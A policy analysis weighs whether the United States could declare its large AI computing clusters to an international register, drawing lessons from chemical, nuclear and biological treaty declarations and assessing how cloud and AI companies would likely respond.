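A president can easily redirect the Defense Production Act. In September 2026, Trump changed its delegations so that the Interior and Energy Departments could each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). He could instruct the Commerce Department on clusters in the same way. Officials could also ask AI chip sellers for their American sales records and check cluster owners' reports against them.

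Consent would avoid most of the legal problems. An owner that agreed in writing to a foreign disclosure would have little basis for a claim under the Trade Secrets Act or for compensation, and inspectors would not need a warrant if the owner invited them in. A president could press companies to consent by making disclosure a condition of federal contracts, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the government. But several courts blocked Biden's attempt to use contracts to require vaccinations, so courts might also block a broad disclosure condition.

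Relying on consent is practical only with a high threshold, which might cover a dozen or so owners. A threshold as low as the MIRI draft's would require a statute.

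## When has the United States declared sensitive sites before?

Congress has twice passed laws requiring facility owners to supply data for an international body. A 1998 act applied to chemical companies, and a 2006 act applied to owners of civilian nuclear sites. In 2001, the United States refused to declare its biological facilities. None of these debates concerned AI chips, so applying them to a register of AI clusters is inference.

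### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own. Some of the same ingredients go into medicines and pesticides, so members must also declare many commercial plants to an organization in The Hague, which sends inspectors to some of them. Ronald Reagan proposed the treaty in 1984 and George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it until April 1997.

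What a company must declare depends on the chemical and the quantity. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave the figures below at a hearing nine days before the vote. The transcript is in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Chemicals | Who reports | Expected in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
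| Schedule 2: direct precursors with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the strictest requirements for chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. For more common chemicals, declarations give a broad tonnage range rather than an exact figure. The White House's *Industry, business support CWC* predicted that more than 90% of the companies covered would do little more than fill out a two-page form once a year, and that only about 140 would face routine inspections.

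Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, did not believe it. He put the number of affected businesses at 3,000 to 8,000 and warned that officials from Iran and China could come knocking on their doors. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who thought big companies would cope with the new rules far better than small ones.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, had the narrower worry that a visitor could copy the company's methods by seeing how it laid out a production line and what temperatures it used. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that officials would ask Dixie beforehand what it wanted to hide, then negotiate an agreement that kept inspectors away from it. The treaty's rules on managed access apply the same idea to challenge inspections. The host can shield sensitive equipment or data as long as inspectors can still find out what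 they came to check, which at Dixie would have been whether the plant was making a banned chemical.

### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

Most large chemical companies supported the convention. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified that the association had worked on the treaty with Republican and Democratic administrations for about 20 years. The association helped write the rules on records and inspections, and its members tested the forms and the inspections before the treaty was final. Webber also argued that the treaty would hold other countries to standards that American companies already met, since American export laws on chemicals were the toughest in the world.

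The treaty also penalizes countries that stay out by restricting its members' trade with them in listed chemicals. American negotiators under Reagan and Bush had insisted on these restrictions to put pressure on rogue states. If the Senate rejected the treaty, allies that had joined would have to apply the restrictions to the United States, which would hurt American exporters.

The association estimated that this would put $500 million to $600 million of trade a year at risk. Even if the whole loss had come from exports, it would have been about 1% of the more than $60 billion the industry exported each year. The trade penalty cannot explain two decades of support, because most of that support came before the penalty was a realistic danger. It probably mattered more as a deadline, since the treaty was going to take effect on April 29, 1997, five days after the Senate vote, whether or not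 the United States joined.

Small businesses were less involved, but their main lobby, the National Federation of Independent Business, did not fight the treaty. *Business backs the CWC* quotes the federation's Dan Danner, who denied that it was opposed and said it now believed the treaty would not affect its members.

### The Senate's price

The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, with 29 Republicans joining all 45 Democrats. In return, skeptics got 28 conditions. The two sides dropped five others that would have kept Bill Clinton from ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

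Several of the conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached would need little rewriting for a compute agreement. If an employee of the international organization leaks American business secrets and causes losses, the president must withhold half of the yearly US contribution until the organization lifts that person's legal immunity or settles the matter. Samples that inspectors take in the United States cannot go to a foreign laboratory. If an owner refuses entry, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Clinton also had to certify that the treaty did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls, but none of the 28 conditions bars Chinese inspectors.

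The implementing act became law in October 1998, almost 18 months after Clinton ratified the treaty. A provision in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The treaty contains no such power and relies on managed access to protect secrets, so a president who turned inspectors away could put the country in breach. Another provision, *22 USC 6724*, keeps inspectors away from pricing, research and personnel data unless the treaty requires access. A compute statute could copy both provisions, but China would probably pass a matching law.

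### Civilian nuclear sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. The United States, as a recognized nuclear power, has no such duty, but in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to accept the same checks at American civilian sites. West Germany and Japan in particular had worried that inspections would raise their companies' costs or expose their trade secrets while American competitors went uninspected. Johnson's offer became a binding agreement in 1980.

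International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections turned out to be a light burden for the United States. Susan Burk, then the acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told the Senate that more than 250 American facilities were eligible for inspection, but that the IAEA had inspected only 17 in over two decades (Burk 2004, *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol*). She described the purpose of the inspections as "basically political". They showed that the United States supported the system and would carry a fair share of its costs. Nobody expected them to uncover anything, since everyone knew that the country had nuclear weapons.

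After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly next to sites they had visited for years. In response, the IAEA wrote a model "Additional Protocol" that requires countries to declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of key equipment, some research, and the use of each building at a nuclear site. It also gives inspectors more access. Burk testified that several close allies hesitated to accept such a large expansion and that the American promise to adopt it too was critical to persuading them.

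The American version copies the model in full but adds a national security exclusion. The United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with them. Under *22 USC 8101*, it will neither declare these activities nor let anyone inspect them. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) adds that Washington can invoke the exclusion without giving a reason. The exclusion also covers sites that contractors own and run, if the work there is critical to American military superiority.

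Managed access protects sites that house both civilian and military work but remain open to inspection. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) records that the United States had told the IAEA it would make "full and repeated use" of both protections.

Even with these protections, the first declaration took 11 years. The United States signed the protocol in June 1998, and George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002. The Senate approved it in March 2004, but Bush first had to certify that managed access procedures were ready. Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, the protocol took effect in January 2009, and the IAEA received the first American list that July.

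### A 266-page list, published by mistake

The draft of that first declaration was 266 pages long and included 14 diagrams of buildings or facilities. Ploughshares' *Confidential US Nuclear Info Posted Online* reports that Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists described it as covering "hundreds" of nuclear sites and activities.

Aftergood could read the draft declaration because the Government Printing Office had accidentally published Congress's copy on its website in May 2009. Congress had a copy because the 2006 act gives it 60 days to review each draft. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) traces the mistake through several offices. The cover was marked "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", an IAEA label with no legal meaning in the United States. House staff did not know how to handle a document that the State Department called "Sensitive but Unclassified".

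Officials told GAO that the leak did not appear to have damaged national security. The agencies had already removed anything with direct security significance, and most of the rest was public. But the officials thought that collecting it all in one document had made it sensitive. The same would be true of a register of AI clusters, because outsiders can find many large data centers one at a time, but a complete list with chip counts would be far more useful to an attacker or a competitor. The document leaked before the IAEA had received it, though people who worry about leaks tend to picture a foreign official as the source.

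China accepted much less. Uribe and colleagues found that the Chinese and Russian protocols cover only dealings with countries that don't have nuclear weapons and give the IAEA none of the extra access rights in the model protocol. American negotiators tolerated this because their main targets were countries like Iraq. A senator who remembers this might reasonably ask whether China would again declare as little as it could.

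### Biological facilities

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise text. On July 25 of that year, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

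Mahley's main objection was that nobody could list all the relevant sites. Almost any biological facility of reasonable size could switch to weapons work, and he estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of such sites. Their number and locations changed often. Any declaration would therefore cover an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

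He contrasted this with chemicals. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants make the dangerous precursors, which are toxic and corrosive and so require recognizable equipment. Unlike an undeclared laboratory, an undeclared chemical plant would look suspicious simply because it was not on the list.

The government was also protecting its biodefense program, which Mahley called the most extensive of any country in the talks. Gaps in the declarations would let a cheater hide violations, but declaring all biodefense work would pose a "truly unbearable" risk to American secrets.

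Drug and biotechnology companies had secrets too. Mahley said that a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of a market and its likely profits, and that even the ordinary layout of a production line could reveal how a company had made it more efficient. A company could conceal sensitive items during a visit, but inspectors might still guess what they were, or a competitor might claim that the company was hiding a weapon. During the negotiations, the drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, had opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only when there was evidence of a violation.

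Some governments also wanted countries that joined the protocol to dissolve their separate export control groups. Mahley said the United States would never accept this.

Supporters of the protocol thought these fears were exaggerated. Shortly before the rejection, the Arms Control Association published an argument that the protocol's confidentiality rules would not unduly burden the United States and that the chairman had been generous on every point Washington considered critical. According to the introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, former ambassador James Leonard told a House subcommittee that finishing the protocol would make the country safer despite its flaws. Leonard may have been right about the balance of risks, but neither argument is an answer to Mahley's point about the list.

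### Why two agreements passed and one failed

The content of the agreements explains the difference better than hostility to treaties does. George W. Bush's administration rejected the biological protocol in July 2001 but sent the nuclear one to the Senate less than ten months later.

| | Chemical | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials list the sites? | Yes, about 2,000 companies | Yes, hundreds of sites and activities | No, thousands or tens of thousands |
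| Were military secrets safe? | Mostly, through managed access and a power to refuse in US law | Yes, through the exclusion | Not in the government's view |
| What did the United States gain? | Rules for rivals and no trade penalties | Wider acceptance by other countries | Very little, in the government's view |
| Did export controls survive? | Yes, and Clinton had to certify it | Yes | Some governments wanted to end them |

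The United States also had less to hide in the two agreements it accepted. Congress had voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons and start destroying the stockpile, and the nuclear protocol did not cover American warheads. The biological protocol would have covered a defense program that the government was expanding.

There are only three cases, and they differ in at least five ways, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. Mahley presented the length of the list as the basic flaw, but a government that mainly wanted to protect its biodefense work would also have had good reason to say so.

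### Would a register of clusters pass?

The answer on listing depends almost entirely on the size threshold. The chemical treaty roughly sorts chemicals by purpose, and those on Schedule 1 have hardly any peaceful use. Officials can't sort chips that way, because the same H100 can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or help design a weapon, so they have to sort clusters by size. At the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips, an American negotiator could repeat most of Mahley's speech.

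A register with a threshold of 100,000 chips looks much more like the chemical treaty. Clusters that large have few owners, and an undeclared one would raise questions, although a data center full of ordinary servers can look similar. Size is also a better sign of danger for computing than for biology, where a small laboratory could do terrible harm.

Keeping declarations current would be harder for computing clusters than it was for chemicals or nuclear material. The United States updates its nuclear declaration once a year, and the White House's *Letter from the President to Congress Concerning Declarations to the IAEA* (2010) listed additions to and deletions from the 2009 version. Reactors take years to build, but a company can fill a finished data hall with chips in a few months. If Congress required its usual 60 days to review each compute declaration and updates were due every 90 days,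 each list would be two months old before China saw it.

An 11-year wait for the first declaration would make the agreement pointless. If algorithms kept improving as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, a job that took 100,000 chips at signing would take less than one chip by then. Progress may well slow before then, and much of the nuclear delay came from a lack of urgency. But a compute agreement would still have to move far faster than either earlier statute did.

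Managed access would help less than its record suggests, because it protects what inspectors might see during a visit, and the sensitive fact in a compute declaration is often the declared number itself. Mahley's complaint that a drug plant's capacity reveals its market applies directly to a company's chip count. Negotiators could borrow the chemical treaty's broad ranges and let an owner report, say, 100,000 to 200,000 chips. China would still learn roughly how much computing power the United States has, but rivals would learn less about any one company's plans.

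The nuclear exclusion would be harder to apply to computing clusters. It hardly limited the IAEA's work, because inspectors were never trying to find American weapons. If two rivals declared their clusters to each other with the same exclusion, each would hide the ones the other most wanted to see. A broad exclusion for contractors could also remove commercial sites, since hyperscalers sell computing to the armed forces. A narrower exclusion might let each government withhold a site's address and purpose but require it to count the site's chips in a national total.

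Trade penalties would also be difficult to recreate. They worked on chemical companies because the treaty was about to take effect without the United States, and foreign members would then have had to restrict trade with it. An agreement between the United States and China could not create that pressure, because it could not take effect without the United States. Even under a wider treaty, it is hard to see who would penalize American AI companies, which lead the market and mostly use chips designed by an American company. Taiwan could in theory withhold chips, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, but both rely heavily on the United States for their defense. Penalties might work better if large foreign markets bought cloud services only from companies whose home governments filed declarations.

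The motive behind Johnson's 1967 offer might apply more easily to AI clusters. He offered to open American civilian sites because other countries would not accept inspections that their American competitors avoided. Governments that let Washington track advanced chips on their territory could likewise ask for a list of American clusters. So far Washington has had less need than Johnson did to offer anything in return, because it can make reporting a condition of buying the chips. That would change if buyers had a good alternative to American chips.

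## Would cloud and AI companies oppose declarations?

Chemical companies helped get the chemical weapons treaty, which requires declarations, through the Senate, while drug makers resisted routine visits under the biological weapons treaty. Cloud and AI companies have not yet had to take a side on declaring clusters abroad, so the best guide is their response when the US government sought cluster reports for its own use. Their trade associations complained about the paperwork but did not try to block the requirement. The companies would probably tolerate a confidential report to the Commerce Department and resist one that was shared with Beijing, although the prediction about sharing is an inference.

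### What the trade associations told Commerce

The most direct evidence comes from comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports on large models and clusters. Three business groups filed comments on the deadline, October 11, 2024. The most detailed is *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The others came from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which has nearly 400 member companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby.

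None of the three asked Commerce to drop cluster reporting. They objected mainly to its frequency. The Chamber wanted one report a year, and the others would have accepted two. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions, and wanted the owner of a cluster already on file to be able to confirm that it was still running without describing it again.

The government expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies. All three groups calculated that this was about 333 hours per company and said it was too low, but none gave a figure of its own. The Chamber explained that a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, safety testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. Much of that work concerned models, so a list of hardware alone would take less time.

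This mild response is only weak evidence of how companies would react to an international declaration. President Biden had already ordered the reports, so lobbyists had more to gain by asking for a lighter version than by opposing them outright. The data would also have stayed with the US government, and CCIA welcomed the confidentiality rule in section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A president who sent the data to China would have to invoke the national-defense exception to that rule, which would remove the protection CCIA had welcomed.

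SIIA came closest to addressing international declarations. It asked Commerce to align its reporting requirements with those other governments were designing, including under the European Union's AI Act, so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. A standard international form for cluster data would help reduce that duplication, but SIIA did not suggest that governments share the information they collected.

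### Statements on related questions

Microsoft and OpenAI were once more open to oversight of computing than their trade associations' comments might suggest. In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that the most capable AI models should run only in licensed data centers. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need an international authority to inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or resources. They thought tracking compute and energy use could help make such an authority workable.

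This is a stronger statement about international oversight of compute than anything in the trade associations' comments. But it is three and a half years old, and OpenAI has since become a much larger business with many more commercial secrets. The statement shows that the company's leaders understood the case for tracking compute, but it does not commit them to supporting a register today.

Later statements by cloud companies were less friendly, though they concerned export controls. In January 2025, Oracle's Ken Glueck called Biden's planned limits on chip exports one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. In March, Google told the officials drafting the AI Action Plan that the same rules put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. Both companies were defending foreign sales, which a register would not restrict.

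Nvidia has been wary of tracking its chips. In August 2025 it publicly rejected putting kill switches and backdoors in them, but by December it had built optional software that customers could install to show where their chips were. A chip seller can accept a voluntary tool that customers control much more easily than a government list of chip serial numbers.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of the large models those customers trained. Objections to that proposal would not automatically apply to a declaration of computing clusters, which could leave out customers' names.

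### The commercial objections

Confidentiality is the strongest stated objection. CCIA called the information "extremely sensitive", and all three groups raised the question of exempting it from public records requests. A rival could use a company's chip count to guess when its next large model might arrive. Negotiators could reduce the harm by using broad ranges, like those in the chemical treaty, or by delaying each entry for six months, since a chip count loses much of its commercial value as the company buys more chips. But a delay would make the register less useful to anyone worried about a sudden buildup.

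Declarations could also expose customers' secrets, although this point is mostly inference. Oracle runs a large site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, and Amazon runs one in Indiana for Anthropic. The chip count at such a site is a good estimate of one customer's computing power. Omitting the customer's name from the declaration would not help much, because people in the industry already know who it is. It would help at ordinary cloud sites, where thousands of customers share the machines and a total reveals little about any of them.

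The associations worried about security. Commerce planned to accept reports by email. SIIA pointed out that sending a password in a second message would not protect an encrypted file if an intruder could read the whole inbox. SIIA wanted an isolated system with strict access controls, and it and CCIA asked the government to collect no more information than it needed.

Better computer security would protect declared information from thieves, but if a declaration goes to China, the information goes directly to the party many companies fear. The only way to protect information from China would be to leave it out. A register could omit serial numbers and details of how chips are linked and still show roughly how much computing power each country has. But it would be harder to check, because inspectors could not match individual chips to sales records.

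The cost of compliance is the weakest of these objections for large owners. Even if the government's estimate was ten times too low, each company would spend 3,333 hours a year on its reports, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $670,000, while the chips in a single cluster at the 2024 threshold cost about $3 billion. A university lab with 16 chips could not afford this, so the objection becomes serious if the threshold is as low as in the MIRI draft.

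Companies may worry most that a register would lead to stricter rules. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) told clients that the Commerce rule would not restrict anything by itself but would collect information that "could lead to further regulation". This worry is reasonable. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) supported strong reporting requirements and suggested extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened. A year later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the draft agreement that would ban large training runs. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

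Supporters of a register cannot fully answer this objection, since an accurate list of clusters would make later limits easier to enforce. Congress could bar officials from using the data to restrict training without a new law, but a later Congress could pass one. The better reply is that a serious accident could lead to limits anyway, and officials would probably write worse ones if they knew nothing about the industry's hardware.

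### How much is left to hide?

Outsiders already publish much of what companies would be reluctant to declare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center in operation as of September, with 946 megawatts for computing equipment alone. No company can plausibly claim that the existence, location or approximate size of such a site is secret.

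However, a power figure does not indicate computing power very precisely, because computing power also depends on which chips are inside. The rough calculation below assumes that standard eight-chip Nvidia servers use all 946 megawatts at their maximum rating, and it ignores networking equipment.

| Chips at the site | Power per server | Number of chips | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
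| All H100s | 10.2 kilowatts | About 742,000 | 742,000 |
| All B200s, a newer model | 14.3 kilowatts | About 529,000 | About 1.2 million |

The second site would have about 60% more computing power than the first while using the same amount of electricity. Public statements often narrow the estimate, since companies like to announce their largest purchases. But a declaration would replace the estimate with a number the owner had certified.

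Without a declaration, the exact mix of chips, the network design, the serial numbers and the smaller sites would remain fairly well hidden. A basic register does not need two of these four. A declaration limited to the location of each very large site and its computing power, rounded to the nearest 100,000 H100s, would therefore disclose rather little that a determined rival could not estimate. The trade-secret objection is much stronger against the full MIRI list.

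Public estimates also weaken the case for having a register at all, because China can study the same satellite images. For sites the size of Colossus 2, a declaration would mainly commit the other government formally to a number that inspectors or intelligence agencies could try to disprove. Declarations would reveal more about sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which get less public attention, but a high threshold would exclude those sites.

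### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signers requested

AI companies have recently sounded much more willing to accept outside control. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reproduces the full text.

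The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention clusters or declarations. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. OpenAI had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The vagueness let people sign despite disagreeing about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but it also means that a signature is not evidence of support for a register.

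Mowshowitz quotes a tally of 546 signers of the letter at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They made up almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of the Google group that the tally covered. Meta's chief scientist also signed. Mowshowitz found SpaceX's AI business conspicuously absent, and his list of prominent signers includes nobody from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Nvidia. This gap does not prove that the cloud and chip companies were hostile, because the letter was aimed at companies that build advanced models. But the request did not come from most of the companies that would have to file declarations.

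Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to tools that would make this possible. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, went further in a personal statement, calling for the capacity to achieve "credible, verifiable international coordination".

A register could well be part of that capacity. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification technology could let the two countries pace AI development without trusting each other naively. But a person can support research on such tools and later reject one that exposes their employer's chips.

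### What Amodei proposed, and who agreed

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the general idea into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
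3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI made the same commitment. This concession is in some ways more intrusive than a register, because an evaluator inside Anthropic might learn how the company trains its models, which a list of chips would not reveal.

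But the information would go to evaluators the company had agreed to work with, not to a foreign government. Evaluators at Anthropic would also see only Anthropic's share of the clusters it rents from companies such as Amazon and Google. A national register would have to cover the rest.

Only the third step could lead directly to a compute declaration. It does not by itself commit a company to anything, because governments would have to do the coordinating.

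The other leading laboratories responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. The table separates what each supported from what a register would require.

| Who | What they supported in 2026 | How it relates to a register |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the July letter | American support for international pacing tools | A register could be one of the tools |
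| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The letter, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace and talks with China | Talks would have to deal with verification |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A slower pace, embedded evaluators and mandatory national safety rules | Indirect, through the company's support for the letter |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A slower pace | None in the endorsement itself |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | A slower pace | None in the endorsement itself |

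Musk's support is notable because SpaceX owns Colossus 2 and would have to declare it. Hassabis runs a laboratory at Google, which also owns many clusters, but he does not set policy for its cloud business. Because the statement is a general one about pace, both companies could still oppose a particular register.

Commercial pressures could weaken these promises. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) mentions competition, the profit motive and Trump's resistance as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026. Investors would want to know whether slower progress meant lower revenue.

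The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was more specific about American law. It proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still considered a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. He described the third step of his September plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

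*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the follow-up was received coldly outside Anthropic. The September agreement on a slower pace had evidently not led to agreement on a law by December.

### Keeping ahead of China

Anthropic wants to protect the American lead in compute, which seems like a reason to oppose declarations. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that stricter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei is projected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

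The company has political as well as commercial concerns. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI for repression and military power, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to neglect safety. It supports discussing AI safety with Chinese experts but thinks these talks work best when the United States has a large lead.

Trump thinks a leading country should not open up, whereas Anthropic thinks a leading country is in the best position to negotiate. By Anthropic's reasoning, the best time to ask China for a list of its clusters would be now, while the United States has the most to bargain with. The paper does not propose this, and safety talks among experts are a much smaller step than exchanging registers.

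A register alone would be compatible with Anthropic's strategy because it would transfer no chips. The MIRI draft would not be, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead. Anthropic could therefore support a register and oppose the limits MIRI wants to base on it. Anthropic would also have some reason to distrust the register, because it believes Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in export controls.

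In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, Amodei had described a different kind of international arrangement, a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, with each member keeping full authority over its own affairs. Such a coalition might want to know where its members' chips were, if only to keep them from reaching adversaries. Declaring clusters to Britain or Japan would also alarm American companies less than declaring them to China, but Washington would learn nothing about Chinese clusters.

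The same essay allows for stronger rules in one case. Amodei thought the government should for now treat AI roughly as it treats aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block dangerous models. But he added that future systems might be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and that stricter rules might then be necessary. Countries already declare nuclear material to an international agency, though he did not conclude that they should declare AI computing clusters too.

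### Is this regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to benefit itself at the expense of competitors or the public. He had already told companies worried about their own models to make them safe themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of a system of government approval.

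Sacks also attacked the compute threshold in the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the threshold of 10^25 training operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the real leaders.

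Critics with different politics have also noticed Anthropic's interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A slower pace could suit a company that is already ahead.

The best defense of Amodei is that he rejects two things a company seeking regulatory capture would normally want. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that following it should not protect a company from liability. His position would leave Anthropic exposed to both regulation and lawsuits. This answers Sacks fairly well on the November essay, but less well on the October bill. The Next Web reported that the bill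 would have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected.

A register is much less open to the charge of regulatory capture than a licensing system. Capture usually requires a barrier to entry, such as a license that established companies can get and newcomers can't. Microsoft's 2023 proposal for licensed data centers had one, and the company's president, Brad Smith, admitted that Microsoft would be in a good position to run them. A register requires an owner to fill in a form after buying its chips, and nobody has to approve the purchase. At the 2024 threshold, the burden would fall on about 15 of the world's richest companies.

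Sacks's complaint about thresholds does apply to registers. Matching the compute of 100,000 H100s takes only about 44,000 B200s, and later chips will reduce the number further, so more and more companies would cross a fixed threshold. Congress could avoid this by covering only the largest owners that together hold, say, 80% of American AI compute. Small companies would then stay exempt however fast chips improved, although MIRI would dislike a rule that ignored powerful small clusters.

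### Owners, tenants and lobbyists

The companies' positions differ partly according to whether they own their chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so the companies they rent from would do most of the reporting. The positions in the table below are inferred from each group's business and its statements on related questions.

| Group | What a register could cost it | Likely position |
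|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Rivals would learn how much compute they rent | Open to a limited register as part of a wider safety agreement |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | Disclosure of capacity, plans and large customers | Would accept confidential reports at home and resist sending them to China |
| Meta and SpaceX | Disclosure of clusters they use for their own models | Uncertain, with little commercial reason to volunteer |
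| Nvidia | Customers' purchases, and fewer sales if limits followed | Probably opposed, especially to serial numbers |

The companies that own the clusters have much more lobbying power than those that rent them, although the gap is shrinking. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report on public disclosures. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years.

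Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year. Nvidia spends much less than Meta. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

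These totals cover everything from copyright to electricity, so they don't show what any company spent on cluster reporting. They also leave out campaign money, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts at more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. Still, the totals suggest that the owners could afford a serious fight over a register.

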